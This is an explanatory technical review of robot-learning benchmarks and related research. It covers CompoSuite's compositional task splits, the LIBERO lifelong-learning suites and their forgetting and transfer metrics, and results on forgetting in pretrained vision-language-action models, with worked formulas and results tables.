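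Nine of the ten methods scored above 0.7 on CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as noise or blur, the type of data that earlier studies mostly used, but none did on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, the model that Agreement ranks highest tends to be a bad one. COT works there but fails on CivilComments, and a hospital without labels has no dependable way to tell which method suits its data.

Spurious correlations seem to cause many of these failures, because a model that relies on a shortcut can be confidently wrong. In the training data for CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people are women, and models confidently classify blond men as not blond. As a check, Yu and colleagues split PACS by type of object, which creates groups without a strong shortcut. The rank correlation, averaged over five methods, was then between 0.64 and 0.79 for every group.

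Even a perfect rank correlation shows only which model is best, and the best model may still be too inaccurate to use. Accuracy can be estimated directly by labelling a small random sample from the shifted data. If a model's true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 200 labelled images will be within about 6 points of it in 95% of cases, provided the images are independent. Two hundred squares cut from a single slide are not independent, so they would give a much less reliable estimate.

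## CompoSuite: testing robots on new combinations of known parts

*CompoSuite* (Mendez, Hussing and colleagues, 2022) builds simulated robot tasks from a short list of parts, so a test task can be new only in how it combines them. This is possible because the designers of a simulator decide exactly what changes between training and test. With real data such as tissue slides, nobody can list every difference, so researchers often have to guess why a model failed.

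### Four arms, four objects, four obstacles, four objectives

CompoSuite has 256 tasks, one for each combination of four robot arms (the IIWA, Jaco, Gen3 and Panda), four objects, four obstacles and four objectives. In one task, the IIWA has to reach around a wall, pick up a dumbbell and put it in a bin. In another, the Jaco has to reach through a doorway, pick up a plate and slide it onto a shelf.

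Mendez and colleagues chose options that require different behaviour. The arms all have seven joints and the same two-finger gripper, but their sizes and joint limits differ. The gripper can grasp the box from above, but it must hold the hollow box by an edge and take the dumbbell and the plate from the side. A wall and a doorway, each placed in front of the object, block opposite parts of the space. The other obstacle options are a wall in front of the goal and no obstacle. The objectives are to place the object in a bin, push it to a target, drop it in a trash can or put it on a shelf.

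In the standard version the robot has no camera. The policy receives about 90 numbers, including the joint angles and the positions of the object, obstacle and goal. None of these measurements gives the object's shape. Sixteen of the numbers form a task descriptor, with a 1 for each of the four elements present and a 0 for the other twelve. The policy outputs eight numbers, seven for the target joint angles and one for opening or closing the gripper.

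The rewards come in stages. In a bin task, moving the gripper towards the object earns

$$R_{\text{reach}}=0.2\,\big(1-\tanh(10\,d)\big)$$

where $d$ is the distance between them. Grasping the object earns 0.3, lifting it up to 0.5, carrying it to the bin up to 0.7, lowering it up to 0.9, and success 1. At each step the policy gets the reward for the best stage reached, not the sum. An attempt lasts up to 500 steps and succeeds if the reward hits 1 at any of them. A policy that holds the box over the bin for most of the attempt collects a large total reward and still fails, so the success rate is the clearer measure.

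### Functional composition

Mendez and colleagues designed the suite around functional composition, where every movement has to suit all the parts at once, rather than around sequences of skills. *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks* compares functional composition to a computer program, where the output of one function is the input of the next. Mendez and colleagues built a modular network this way, with a small module for each of the 16 elements. The obstacle module passes its output to the object module, which passes its own to the objective module, and the arm module then produces the joint angles. To replace a Jaco with an IIWA, you swap the last module and keep the other three. A fifth arm would need only one more module and add 64 tasks.

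The swap works only if every arm module can use the output of the first three modules. Training on many combinations encourages this, because each module has to work with many other modules.

### Easy and hard splits of the same tasks

The difficulty of a composition test depends on which combinations are in the training set. Four tasks can include every element once if each uses a different arm, object, obstacle and objective. But the IIWA arm would then always appear with the same object, and the policy could not learn which behaviour depends on the arm and which on the object. Xing and colleagues' robot had the same problem when each camera position came with its own instruction.

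Sixteen tasks can show every pair of elements. There are six ways to choose two of the four categories and 16 pairs for each, so 96 pairs in all. One task contains six pairs, so no set smaller than 16 could cover them. This set does it, with the obstacle and objective in each cell:

| | Box | Dumbbell | Plate | Hollow box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIWA | None, bin | Object wall, trash can | Doorway, shelf | Goal wall, push |
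| Jaco | Object wall, push | None, shelf | Goal wall, trash can | Doorway, bin |
| Gen3 | Doorway, trash can | Goal wall, bin | None, push | Object wall, shelf |
| Panda | Goal wall, shelf | Doorway, push | Object wall, bin | None, trash can |

Even a large training set can leave out a pair of elements. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) uses a split that withholds all 4 × 4 = 16 tasks combining the Panda with the object wall, leaving 240 for training. A random split with 224 training tasks withholds twice as many, but it is arguably easier because about 95% of such splits include every combination of three elements in the training set. The test tasks are then new only as combinations of four. With 56 random training tasks, about 37% of the three-way combinations are missing, along with one or two pairs on average.

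In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this coverage matters. In the simulated tasks, a robot picks up one of four objects, places it in one of four containers and presses one of four buttons, giving 64 combinations. A policy trained on four tasks that together included every element succeeded on 0.4% of attempts at unseen combinations. A policy trained on 16 tasks that covered every pair succeeded on 78.2%, almost the same as the 78.6% overall success rate of a policy trained on all 64. This is indirect evidence about CompoSuite, because the elements combined here are steps performed in sequence.

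Wang and colleagues also gave the four-task policy one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the other 60 rose from 0.4% to 54.7%. This does not test composition, because the policy had now seen every combination. But training from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations worked much less well. The four-task policy had probably already learned the movements and needed the extra demonstrations to connect new instructions to them.

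### Results on unseen combinations

Mendez and colleagues compared three agents, all trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm for 10 million steps per task. The single-task agent uses a separate network for each task, so it has no network for an unseen task. The multi-task agent uses one ordinary network for all tasks and uses the descriptor to distinguish them. The modular agent has about as many parameters as the multi-task agent, divided among its 16 modules.

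On the training tasks, the single-task agent succeeded about 40% of the time. With 56 training tasks, the multi-task and modular agents did only slightly better. With 224, the modular agent succeeded about twice as often as the single-task agent, while the multi-task agent did not improve.

The next table gives zero-shot success, meaning success on unseen combinations without any practice on them.

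| Training tasks | Multi-task | Modular |
|---|---|---|
| 224 random tasks | 41% | 88% |
| 56 random tasks | 18% | 8% |
| 32 of the 64 IIWA tasks | 49% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 bin tasks | 22% | 40% |
| 32 of the 64 hollow-box tasks | 13% | 12% |
| 32 of the 64 tasks without an obstacle | 18% | 9% |
| 56 tasks, only one with the bin objective | 9% | 1% |
| 56 tasks, only one with the hollow box | 9% | 1% |
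| 56 tasks, only one with the object wall | 3% | 1% |
| 56 tasks, only one with the IIWA | 0% | 0% |

In the last four rows, the test consists of the other tasks that contain the rare element.

With 224 training tasks, both agents did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. The multi-task agent's 41% therefore reflects its trouble learning the training tasks more than its ability to recombine their parts. With 56 tasks, both agents lost most of their success on new combinations. The larger set also gave the agents four times as much training data, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from more combinations and how much from more data.

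Mendez and colleagues suggest that the modular agent does badly with few tasks because each module trains only on tasks containing its element. An object module trains on about eight of the 32 IIWA tasks. But it also trains on about eight tasks in the bin setting, where the modular agent scored 40%, so the small number of tasks per module can't be the whole explanation.

The arm seems to be the hardest element to swap. When only one training task had the bin objective, the multi-task agent succeeded on 30% of new bin tasks that used the same arm as that task and 3% of those that used a different arm. The agent also did best on unseen combinations when every task used the IIWA arm.

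An agent might succeed on an unseen task by reusing its policy for a similar one. Mendez and colleagues tested for this by changing one element of the task descriptor at a time. Naming the wrong arm, object or objective lowered success considerably, especially for the modular agent, so the agents had learned different behaviour for different arms, objects and objectives. Naming the wrong obstacle had much less effect, particularly on the multi-task agent. Some new obstacle combinations may therefore require little new behaviour, and the suite's 256 tasks may overstate its variety.

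They also tested whether an agent's success on an unseen task depended on how well the most suitable policy from a neighbouring training task worked on it. The relationship was weak, with an $R^2$ of 0.19 for the multi-task agent and 0.03 for the modular one. This is some evidence that the agents weren't simply copying what they did on neighbouring tasks, though the modular agent succeeded on so many test tasks that there was little variation to explain.

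Impossible tasks are not a major cause of the low scores. At least one agent managed some success on 255 of the 256.

### Learning from recorded attempts

Training one agent on 224 tasks took about 12 days with 224 parallel processes. To reduce the computation needed for experiments, *Robotic Manipulation Datasets for Offline Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, Mendez-Mendez and colleagues, 2023) provides four datasets of recorded attempts at all 256 tasks, each with a million steps per task. The expert data comes from policies that succeed 90% of the time, and the medium data from policies that succeed 30% of the time. The third dataset records the early training of separate agents, with about 1% success. The fourth samples the attempts an agent made while improving to 30% success.

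Hussing and colleagues tested behavioural cloning and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which uses the recorded rewards to favour actions that led to better results. They ran each with an ordinary network and with a modular one. These are the success rates on unseen combinations:

| Training data | Cloning | Modular cloning | IQL | Modular IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 tasks, expert | 73% | 88% | 68% | 86% |
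| 224 tasks, medium | 21% | 22% | 24% | 38% |
| 76 tasks expert, 148 early training | 7% | 17% | 7% | 18% |
| 56 tasks, expert, one with the hollow box | 8% | 25% | 11% | 14% |
| 56 tasks, expert, one with the bin objective | 6% | 13% | 7% | 16% |
| 56 tasks, expert, one with the IIWA | 2% | 11% | 3% | 18% |
| 56 tasks, expert, one with the object wall | 2% | 10% | 2% | 4% |

An ordinary network trained only to imitate good demonstrations reached 73% on the random split. Ordinary networks can therefore recombine known parts better than the multi-task agent did when it reached 41% on a split of the same size. But in the last four rows, the same kind of network succeeded on 88% to 95% of its training tasks and on at most 8% of the unseen ones.

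The mixture of expert and early-training data is more like what a laboratory might have, with good demonstrations of some tasks and poor attempts at others. The 76 expert tasks include all 16 elements equally often, so in principle a policy could learn each element from them and apply it to the other 148 tasks. Modular cloning succeeded on 35% of the 224 training tasks, about what it would score by solving only the 76 expert tasks. Cloning could fail on the others because the descriptor identifies them, so the policy learns to imitate their bad data.

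The modular network did better than the ordinary one in every row, but the comparison may favour it. The expert and medium data came from modular policies, which may be easier for a network of similar design to imitate. The smaller differences are also uncertain because each figure comes from three training runs with one attempt per test task.

### Generating data for missing combinations

Another approach is to generate the missing data. In *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control*, Pham, Hussing and colleagues (2025) had expert data for only 14 of the 64 IIWA tasks. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps, to produce simulated robot experience for the other 50. The model has a separate encoder for each object, obstacle and objective, and learns how these should influence one another.

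The method works in rounds:

1. Train the generator on all the data collected so far.
2. Generate about a million steps of experience for each missing task.
3. Train a policy for each of these tasks on the generated data alone.
4. Test the policies in the simulator, and add a task's generated data to the training set if its policy succeeds often enough (at first, more than 80% of the time).

After four rounds, policies trained this way averaged 55% success on 32 test tasks, 22 percentage points more than at the start. Pham and colleagues also tried a standard method that combined the same expert data with 100,000 steps of practice on each test task. It almost never succeeded.

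Unlike the results above, the 55% is not zero-shot, because the method uses test attempts to decide which generated data to keep. Pham and colleagues also report the best policy found for each task over all rounds, which favours lucky results. The average for individual rounds also rose, so luck does not explain the whole gain. They estimate that the method uses about 20,000 simulator steps per task. That figure covers ten attempts per round, but they also tested each policy repeatedly during training to find its best version, which takes more steps.

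Even poor generated data can be a useful starting point. On two test tasks, policies trained only on generated data succeeded 8% and 12% of the time. Further training in the simulator, starting from that data, raised success to 80–100% within 500,000 steps. A standard agent that started with no data had not succeeded once after 5 million steps.

Pham and colleagues repeated the main experiment with all four arms and 56 of the 256 tasks. Separate encoders still helped, but slightly less. They also trained an ordinary generator, without separate encoders, on training sets of different sizes. With more than 182 tasks, policies trained on the data it generated earned on average within 15% of the reward of policies trained on real expert data, but with 56 tasks the gap was far larger. Random splits that put most of the 256 tasks in training are now too easy to show much about composition.

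### Who decides what the parts are?

Mendez and colleagues chose the parts, and every state includes a descriptor that identifies them. A robot in a kitchen has no such descriptor, so it has to see that an object is a plate and work out that a plate needs a different grasp from a box. CompoSuite can supply camera images, but the main results don't use them, so they test recombination with perception already solved.

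The best way to divide the computation may also differ from the division in the task names. In the original modular network, the arm module comes last, so the other modules receive no information about the arm. Pham and colleagues trained a policy that learned the connections between its parts. After training on the same 14 tasks, it succeeded on unseen tasks about twice as often as the original network. In their generator, every component attended most to the arm. This makes physical sense because the best route around a wall depends on the arm's reach.

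Keeping parts separate can even make a task impossible. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, a robot had to put two objects into two different containers. The instruction named both objects but only the second object's container, so the robot had to choose a different container for the first object. A modular policy given only the current part of the instruction had no information about which container to avoid, so more training data could not help. A policy given the whole instruction put the first object in the wrong container much less often when its training set covered every pairing of first object and second container.

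### Recombining parts on real robots

In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested a real robot arm on new combinations of familiar conditions. The arm had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and its texture, with four values for each, giving 1,024 possible combinations. They demonstrated 16 of these ten times each: a base setting and the 15 settings that differed from it in one factor. They then tested the arm on settings that differed from the base in two factors, so every test included a pair of values that had not appeared together in these demonstrations.

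The policy succeeded in 59 of 90 tests with BridgeData V2, a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations, and in 28 without it. A policy trained with BridgeData V2 and 160 demonstrations of only the base setting succeeded in 22, so the earlier data was not enough by itself. The table shows how many of the nine tests for each pair the best policy passed.

| | Fork type | Container type | Table height | Table texture |
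|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fork position | 8 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Fork type | | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Container type | | | 5 | 6 |
| Table height | | | | 4 |

The worst pair was fork position and table height. Both change the grasp, so a new combination requires a movement that no demonstration contained. Pairs that included table texture, which affects only appearance, succeeded in 23 of 36 tests (64%), and the other pairs in 36 of 54 (67%). These counts give little support to Gao and colleagues' suggestion that pairs combine best when at least one factor affects only appearance. The clearer pattern is that fork type combined well with every other factor, with success in 32 of 36 tests, probably because the forks were similar enough to pick up in much the same way.

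They then moved the robot to two unfamiliar kitchens, and in some tests also changed the fork, container or table height. The policy trained on the same varied data and BridgeData V2 succeeded in 24 of 40 attempts. This rose to 31 when the 16 settings were chosen by still changing one factor at a time but keeping the earlier changes, so that the demonstrations covered more varied combinations. The robot succeeded once when the demonstrations had no variation.

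In Gao and colleagues' own simulations, robots recombined two factors well without any earlier data. They suggest that real robots need earlier data because real scenes also vary in small, uncontrolled ways. Their real experiments also included more changes that affect the robot's movements, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

*Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) describes a smaller real-robot test with four coloured cubes and four plates in the same colours. The training data had 20 demonstrations of each same-colour pair and none of the other 12 pairs. This is the hard kind of split, where every cube and plate appears in training but always with the same partner. A policy could fit all the demonstrations by matching colours and ignoring the plate named in the instruction. A policy trained with CRAFT, the paper's proposed method, succeeded more often on the 12 new pairs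 than one trained with the comparison method, and it kept a high success rate on the four familiar pairs.

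## LIBERO as designed: learning manipulation tasks one after another

In LIBERO, a policy learns tasks one at a time, whereas CompoSuite policies are trained on many tasks together before being tested on a new combination. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which kinds of knowledge a policy retains as it learns new tasks, and which kinds help with later ones. They distinguish declarative knowledge, or knowledge of things (what ketchup looks like, where the plate is), from procedural knowledge, or knowledge of how to act (how to pull a drawer open). Most earlier research on lifelong learning used images or text, where declarative knowledge matters most. A robot needs both kinds, so Liu and colleagues built sets of tasks in which mainly one kind changes from task to task.

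### How a task is made

The instructions come from Ego4D, a large collection of videos of everyday activities with written descriptions. Liu and colleagues reduced the descriptions to templates such as "Open ...", then filled in objects available in their simulator. For each instruction they chose a suitable scene, such as a kitchen, and wrote a file that lists the objects and where each may start. The file also defines the goal as a set of conditions that must all be true. For the instruction to open the top drawer of a cabinet and put the bowl in it, the goal is

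$$\text{Open}(\text{top drawer})\;\wedge\;\text{In}(\text{bowl},\,\text{top drawer})$$

An attempt succeeds if both conditions hold in the simulator, however the robot achieved them. The task-generation process could produce any number of tasks, but Liu and colleagues chose a fixed set of 130 so that teams could compare results. Human operators recorded 50 demonstrations of each task by steering the simulated arm with a 3D mouse.

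Starting positions vary little within a task. In the file for the drawer task, the bowl starts somewhere in a square 5 centimetres wide and always faces the same way, and the cabinet starts within a square 2 centimetres wide. LIBERO therefore tests how a robot copes with changes between tasks much more than with variation within one.

### What each suite changes

The tasks form four suites. The largest, LIBERO-100, is split into 90 short tasks for pretraining and ten long ones, known as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, for the lifelong learning test.

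| Suite | Tasks | What changes | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 10 | Where the target bowl starts | The bowl, the plate it goes on, the other objects | Move the bowl on the stove to the plate |
| Object | 10 | The object to pick up | The action and the basket it goes in | Put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | 10 | What the robot has to do | The objects and their layout | Turn on the stove |
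| LIBERO-100, short | 90 | All of these | Nothing in particular | Close the microwave |
| LIBERO-100, long | 10 | All of these | Nothing in particular | Put a mug in the microwave and close it |

Spatial scenes contain two identical bowls, so the robot has to identify which location the instruction refers to. Liu and colleagues treat Spatial and Object as tests of declarative knowledge and Goal as a test of procedural knowledge.

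The separation is only approximate. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) lists what varies in each suite, and in Goal the object and destination change along with the action. One Goal task is to put a bowl on the stove, and another is to put a wine bottle on a rack. In Spatial, one bowl sits in a drawer and another on top of a cabinet, so a new location can also require a new movement. Greater forgetting on Goal than on Spatial is therefore weak evidence that a policy remembers places better than actions.

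### Scoring a robot that keeps learning

Suppose a robot learns $K$ tasks in order. Let $c_{\tau,k}$ be its success rate on task $k$ after learning tasks 1 to $\tau$. For each task $k$, Liu and colleagues test the policy before training starts and after every five passes through the demonstrations, up to 50. This gives 11 checkpoints, and $c_{k,k,e}$ is the success rate after $e$ passes. They keep the best checkpoint, whose score is $c_{k,k}$, and treat learning as if it had stopped there.

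Forgetting, or negative backward transfer (NBT), is the average drop from that best score:

$$\text{NBT}_k=\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{\tau=k+1}^{K}\big(c_{k,k}-c_{\tau,k}\big)$$

In a sequence of three tasks, suppose the robot scores 0.8 on task 1 when it learns it, 0.5 after task 2 and 0.4 after task 3. The drops from 0.8 are 0.3 and 0.4, so forgetting on task 1 is their average, 0.35. If the score on task 2 falls from 0.7 to 0.6 after task 3, forgetting on task 2 is 0.1. The formula gives no value for the last task, because nothing comes after it, and Ruiz and colleagues set it to zero. The average over the three tasks is then 0.15. A negative value would mean that later learning improved performance on earlier tasks.

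Forward transfer (FWT) is the average success rate over the 11 checkpoints while the robot learns the current task:

$$\text{FWT}_k=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{e\in\{0,5,\dots,50\}}c_{k,k,e}$$

The third measure, area under the curve (AUC), combines learning and remembering:

$$\text{AUC}_k=\frac{1}{K-k+1}\Big(\text{FWT}_k+\sum_{\tau=k+1}^{K}c_{\tau,k}\Big)$$

If task 1 in the example has a forward transfer of 0.6, its AUC is the average of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which is 0.5. Liu and colleagues average each measure over all the tasks in a suite.

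The name "forward transfer" is misleading, because a policy that learns quickly gets a high score even if it transfers nothing from earlier tasks. If a policy scores 0 before training, 0.4 at the next checkpoint and 0.8 from then on, its forward transfer is 0.69. A slower policy that gains 0.1 per checkpoint until it too reaches 0.8 gets 0.47. The calculation doesn't measure whether earlier tasks helped, and LIBERO's average includes the first task, when there is nothing to transfer.

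Measuring transfer requires a comparison with the same learner starting without the earlier tasks. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, made that comparison part of their definition. Their benchmark has ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as hammering and closing a window, and the main sequence runs through all ten twice. A policy learns each task by reinforcement learning for a million steps. If $A_k$ is its average success during that training and $A_k^{\text{alone}}$ is the same average for a policy trained only on task $k$, then

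$$\text{FT}_k=\frac{A_k-A_k^{\text{alone}}}{1-A_k^{\text{alone}}}$$

The denominator is the room for improvement. Suppose the fast policy above would score 0.69 with or without the earlier tasks, and the slow one would score 0.30 without them. The fast policy scores 0.22 higher than the slow one on LIBERO's measure, but on the Continual World measure it scores 0 and the slow one scores 0.24.

Wołczyk and colleagues also measured transfer between each pair of tasks. Few pairs interfered with each other, and only slightly. From the best pairs, they estimated that a policy that remembers everything useful should score at least 0.46 on the main sequence. Existing methods limited forgetting fairly well but struggled to beat simple baselines on forward transfer. The comparison requires training a separate policy on every task, and the result depends on how well those policies are tuned.

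### Three ways to limit forgetting

Liu and colleagues tested one method from each main family. Experience replay stores some data from each task and mixes it into later training. In LIBERO's standard setting, it stores 1,000 samples per task, about 20% of the data.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores no demonstrations. It estimates how important each parameter $\theta_i$ was to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones:

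$$\text{loss on the new task}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

The weight $F_i$ is based on Fisher information and is large if a small change to $\theta_i$ would strongly affect the policy's probability of taking the demonstrated actions.

PackNet divides the network among the tasks. After training on a task, it keeps the most important 25% of the available parameters, resets the rest, retrains the ones it kept and then freezes them. Training on later tasks cannot change the frozen parameters, but each new task has less of the network to use. If every task uses a quarter of the available parameters, the tenth starts with about 7.5% of the network.

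The comparison also included two simpler approaches. Sequential fine-tuning trains on each task in turn. Multitask training uses all the demonstrations at once; lifelong learning doesn't allow this, but it gives a rough upper limit on performance.

### The 2023 results

Liu and colleagues tested each of these five approaches with three policy networks on four suites, using three random seeds, for a total of 180 experiments. The table gives results for the network that did best overall, which uses a ResNet (a standard image network) to process each camera image and a transformer to combine information over time. Each cell lists forward transfer, forgetting and AUC.

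| Method | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 0.72, 0.81, 0.20 | 0.78, 0.76, 0.26 | 0.77, 0.82, 0.22 | 0.54, 0.63, 0.15 |
| Experience replay | 0.65, 0.27, 0.56 | 0.67, 0.43, 0.44 | 0.64, 0.34, 0.49 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.32 |
| EWC | 0.23, 0.33, 0.06 | 0.56, 0.69, 0.16 | 0.32, 0.48, 0.06 | 0.13, 0.22, 0.02 |
| PackNet | 0.55, 0.07, 0.63 | 0.60, 0.17, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.06, 0.75 | 0.22, 0.08, 0.25 |
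| Multitask (AUC only) | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Sequential fine-tuning had the highest forward transfer on every suite, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the lifelong learning algorithms hurt forward transfer. Given how they define forward transfer, it is safer to conclude that these algorithms slow learning of the current task. This is expected, because replay uses part of each training step on old data, EWC penalises changes to the weights, and PackNet has fewer parameters available to train. The experiment does not show that sequential fine-tuning transferred anything from earlier tasks.

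The robot forgot the earlier tasks almost completely. If success on each task dropped to zero as soon as the robot learned the next one, the AUC for ten tasks would be about 0.29 times the forward transfer, assuming similar learning speed on each task. That would be 0.21 for Spatial, 0.23 for Goal and 0.16 for Long, close to the measured values of 0.20, 0.22 and 0.15.

EWC's results show why a forgetting score needs to be read alongside AUC. On Long, EWC forgot less than replay (0.22 against 0.32), but its AUC was 0.02, which means it had learned almost nothing that it could forget. It sometimes had the lowest training loss of the three algorithms but succeeded far less often than replay, because a cloned policy's small errors add up.

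PackNet had the best AUC of the three algorithms on every suite except Long, where Liu and colleagues suspect it ran out of capacity. In theory PackNet forgets nothing, yet its forgetting scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. One likely reason is that Liu and colleagues recorded its initial scores before resetting and retraining parameters, so any damage from that step counts as forgetting.

Chance probably inflates all the forgetting scores as well, because each success rate comes from 20 attempts and the starting score is the best of several. If five checkpoints each had a true success rate of 70%, the highest measured rate would average just over 80%. A later test would tend to be near 70%, and the difference would look like forgetting. This effect is far too small to explain the drops under sequential fine-tuning.

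No image network did best in every case. With replay, the ResNet had a higher AUC than the vision transformer on Spatial, Goal and Long, but a lower one on Object (0.44 against 0.57), the suite with the most varied objects. With PackNet, the only significant difference was on Long, where the vision transformer scored 0.34 and the ResNet 0.25. The choice of network for combining successive images mattered more. With replay, using a recurrent network instead of a transformer for this cut the AUC on Long from 0.32 to 0.08.

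The content of the instructions hardly mattered. Liu and colleagues encoded them with three language models, BERT, CLIP and GPT-2, and compared these with a version in which the policy received only a label such as "Task 5". AUC on Long ranged from 0.30 to 0.35 for the language models and was 0.33 for the label, with no significant differences. They suggest that the encoded sentences served only to tell tasks apart. A policy needs nothing more in a suite of ten tasks, so the result does not show whether language would help with a richer set of instructions.

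The order of the tasks mattered, significantly for PackNet. A robot in a real home cannot choose the order of its tasks, so results from one fixed sequence can be misleading.

Liu and colleagues also pretrained policies on the 90 short tasks before testing them on Long, and some combinations of network and algorithm did worse than without pretraining. The pretraining may have been poor. When the three networks learned the 90 tasks together, none succeeded in more than 5% of attempts at any of the nine tasks that involve putting groceries in a basket. Three of the ten Long tasks require putting two grocery items in a basket.

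Maps of which image regions influenced the policies show that the arm and the destination affected them more than the object they had to pick up, and that bare patches of table sometimes affected them too. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the policies' failure to generalise between tasks to such spurious correlations. Irrelevant regions had more influence after pretraining. But the maps were a poor guide to success, since replay and EWC produced similar maps and very different scores.

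### Large pretrained models still forget without replay

The 2023 policies were small networks, mostly trained from scratch. VLA models are much larger and already pretrained, which might protect them from forgetting. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Huihan Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with π0 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 on the same suites. The table compares forgetting on Object and Long.

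| Policy | Object, no replay | Object, replay | Long, no replay | Long, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet and transformer (2023) | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| π0 | 0.70 | −0.01 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The large models forgot about as much as the small one when they trained on each task's demonstrations without replay, despite the paper's title. GR00T N1.5 succeeded on 85% of attempts at Long tasks just after learning them, then lost almost all of that ability. EWC barely helped either model. These findings from 2023 still hold.

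Replay left a good deal of forgetting in 2023, but it leaves almost none with the large models. Part of the improvement comes from other changes to the experiment. When Huihan Liu and colleagues retested a small transformer policy with replay, using a filtered version of the demonstrations, its forgetting was only 0.13 on Object and 0.19 on Long. The large models still did clearly better, and by a wider margin when replay data was scarce. With 100 samples per task, about 2% of the data, their forgetting was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 for the small policies. With ten samples, forgetting was heavy in every model.

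### Fine-tuning by trial and error

Sequential fine-tuning can work without replay if the robot learns from reward instead of demonstrations. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained a large VLA model, OpenVLA-OFT, on five tasks in turn from each of three suites. The model received a reward only when it succeeded. They also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights $W_0$ and learns a compact correction, the product of two thin matrices:

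$$W=W_0+BA$$

After learning the five tasks one after another, the model succeeded on 81% of attempts on Spatial, 93% on Object and 90% on Long. Training on the five tasks together gave 86%, 96% and 91%. Forgetting was at most one percentage point, and it stayed low when each task had its own camera position, lighting or robot location. Adding EWC to the same training lowered the final success rate on all three suites.

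Hu and colleagues then removed one component at a time on LIBERO-Spatial. The last column gives success on five other tasks in the suite, which the model never practised.

| Version | Success after five tasks | Forgetting (points) | Success on unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Demonstrations instead of reward | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| All weights trained, no LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |
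| Small network | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |

The small network's forgetting score looks mild, even though its success rate fell from 67% to 13%. The network lost most of its ability on the later tasks before it was trained on them and never recovered it, so there was little further loss for the formula to include.

Hu and colleagues attribute the benefit of the first ingredient, reinforcement learning, to its changing the model less. Training on demonstrations raises the probability of the recorded action even if the model would almost never have produced it. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen or weaken actions the model already produces, so the model moves away from its starting point gradually. The benefit of LoRA is harder to explain. A version with a much larger correction, rank 512 instead of 32, also forgot only 0.6 points, so compactness alone does not explain it. Hu and colleagues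 suggest that LoRA stops a few layers from changing much more than the rest.

A longer test with 30 tasks in a row also showed little forgetting. However, the method is demanding. The model must already succeed sometimes to earn any reward, so it was first trained on a few demonstrations and given tasks it could already partly do. Its success rate started at 57% on Spatial and 83% on Long. It then made 10,240 attempts at each Spatial task. At half a minute per attempt, a single real robot would need about 85 hours for one task, plus the time to reset the scene.

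### Forgetting on real arms

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* that LIBERO is too easy a test of memory. They say that its tasks resemble each other and that VLA developers often include standard benchmarks in pretraining data. They add that earlier studies computed the range of the robot's actions from all the tasks in advance, which a robot learning in sequence could not do.

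They trained π0.5 on two sequences of real-robot tasks, five for one arm and five for two arms, including folding clothes. Scores run from 0 to 100, with credit for partial progress.

| Training | One arm: final score | One arm: change on earlier tasks | Two arms: final score | Two arms: change on earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| Experience replay | 97.2 | +1.5 | 97.2 | +1.9 |
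| All tasks together, same computation | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |

The results of Zhu and colleagues give little support to their conclusion that VLA models forget more on real data than in simulation. The losses of 69 and 81 points without replay are close to the 0.56 to 0.76 that Huihan Liu and colleagues found on LIBERO, although the formulas and scoring differ. Replay worked as well on the real arms as in the simulator, and even storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough. On this question, LIBERO's main result has carried over to real robots, at least for short sequences in one laboratory.

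Replay still needs sensible settings. When only 5% of training batches came from the stored data, earlier tasks lost 21 points.

### What pretraining contributes

Huihan Liu and colleagues trained three versions of π0 with replay. One was first pretrained on web images, text and robot data, one only on the web data, and one started from scratch. The figures are averages over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites, with 1,000 stored samples per task.

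| Starting point | Success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Web and robot data | 86% | −0.03 |
| Web data only | 90% | 0.02 |
| From scratch | 66% | −0.04 |
| Small transformer, from scratch | 68% | 0.19 |

Pretraining clearly helped π0 learn the tasks, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found in 2023. But it can't explain why π0 forgot almost nothing in this setting, because π0 forgot just as little without it. The small transformer learned about as well as π0 without pretraining but forgot much more, so something else about π0 must matter, perhaps its size or the way it generates actions. Robot data didn't help in this setting either. With only ten stored samples per task, however, the version pretrained on robot data forgot less than the other two.

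The two results on pretraining are compatible. The 2023 policies were small and were pretrained on 90 tasks in the same simulator, many of which they never mastered, while π0 was pretrained on far larger and more varied data. The earlier warning about pretraining still applies to small-scale pretraining of that kind, but it is no longer a good general rule.

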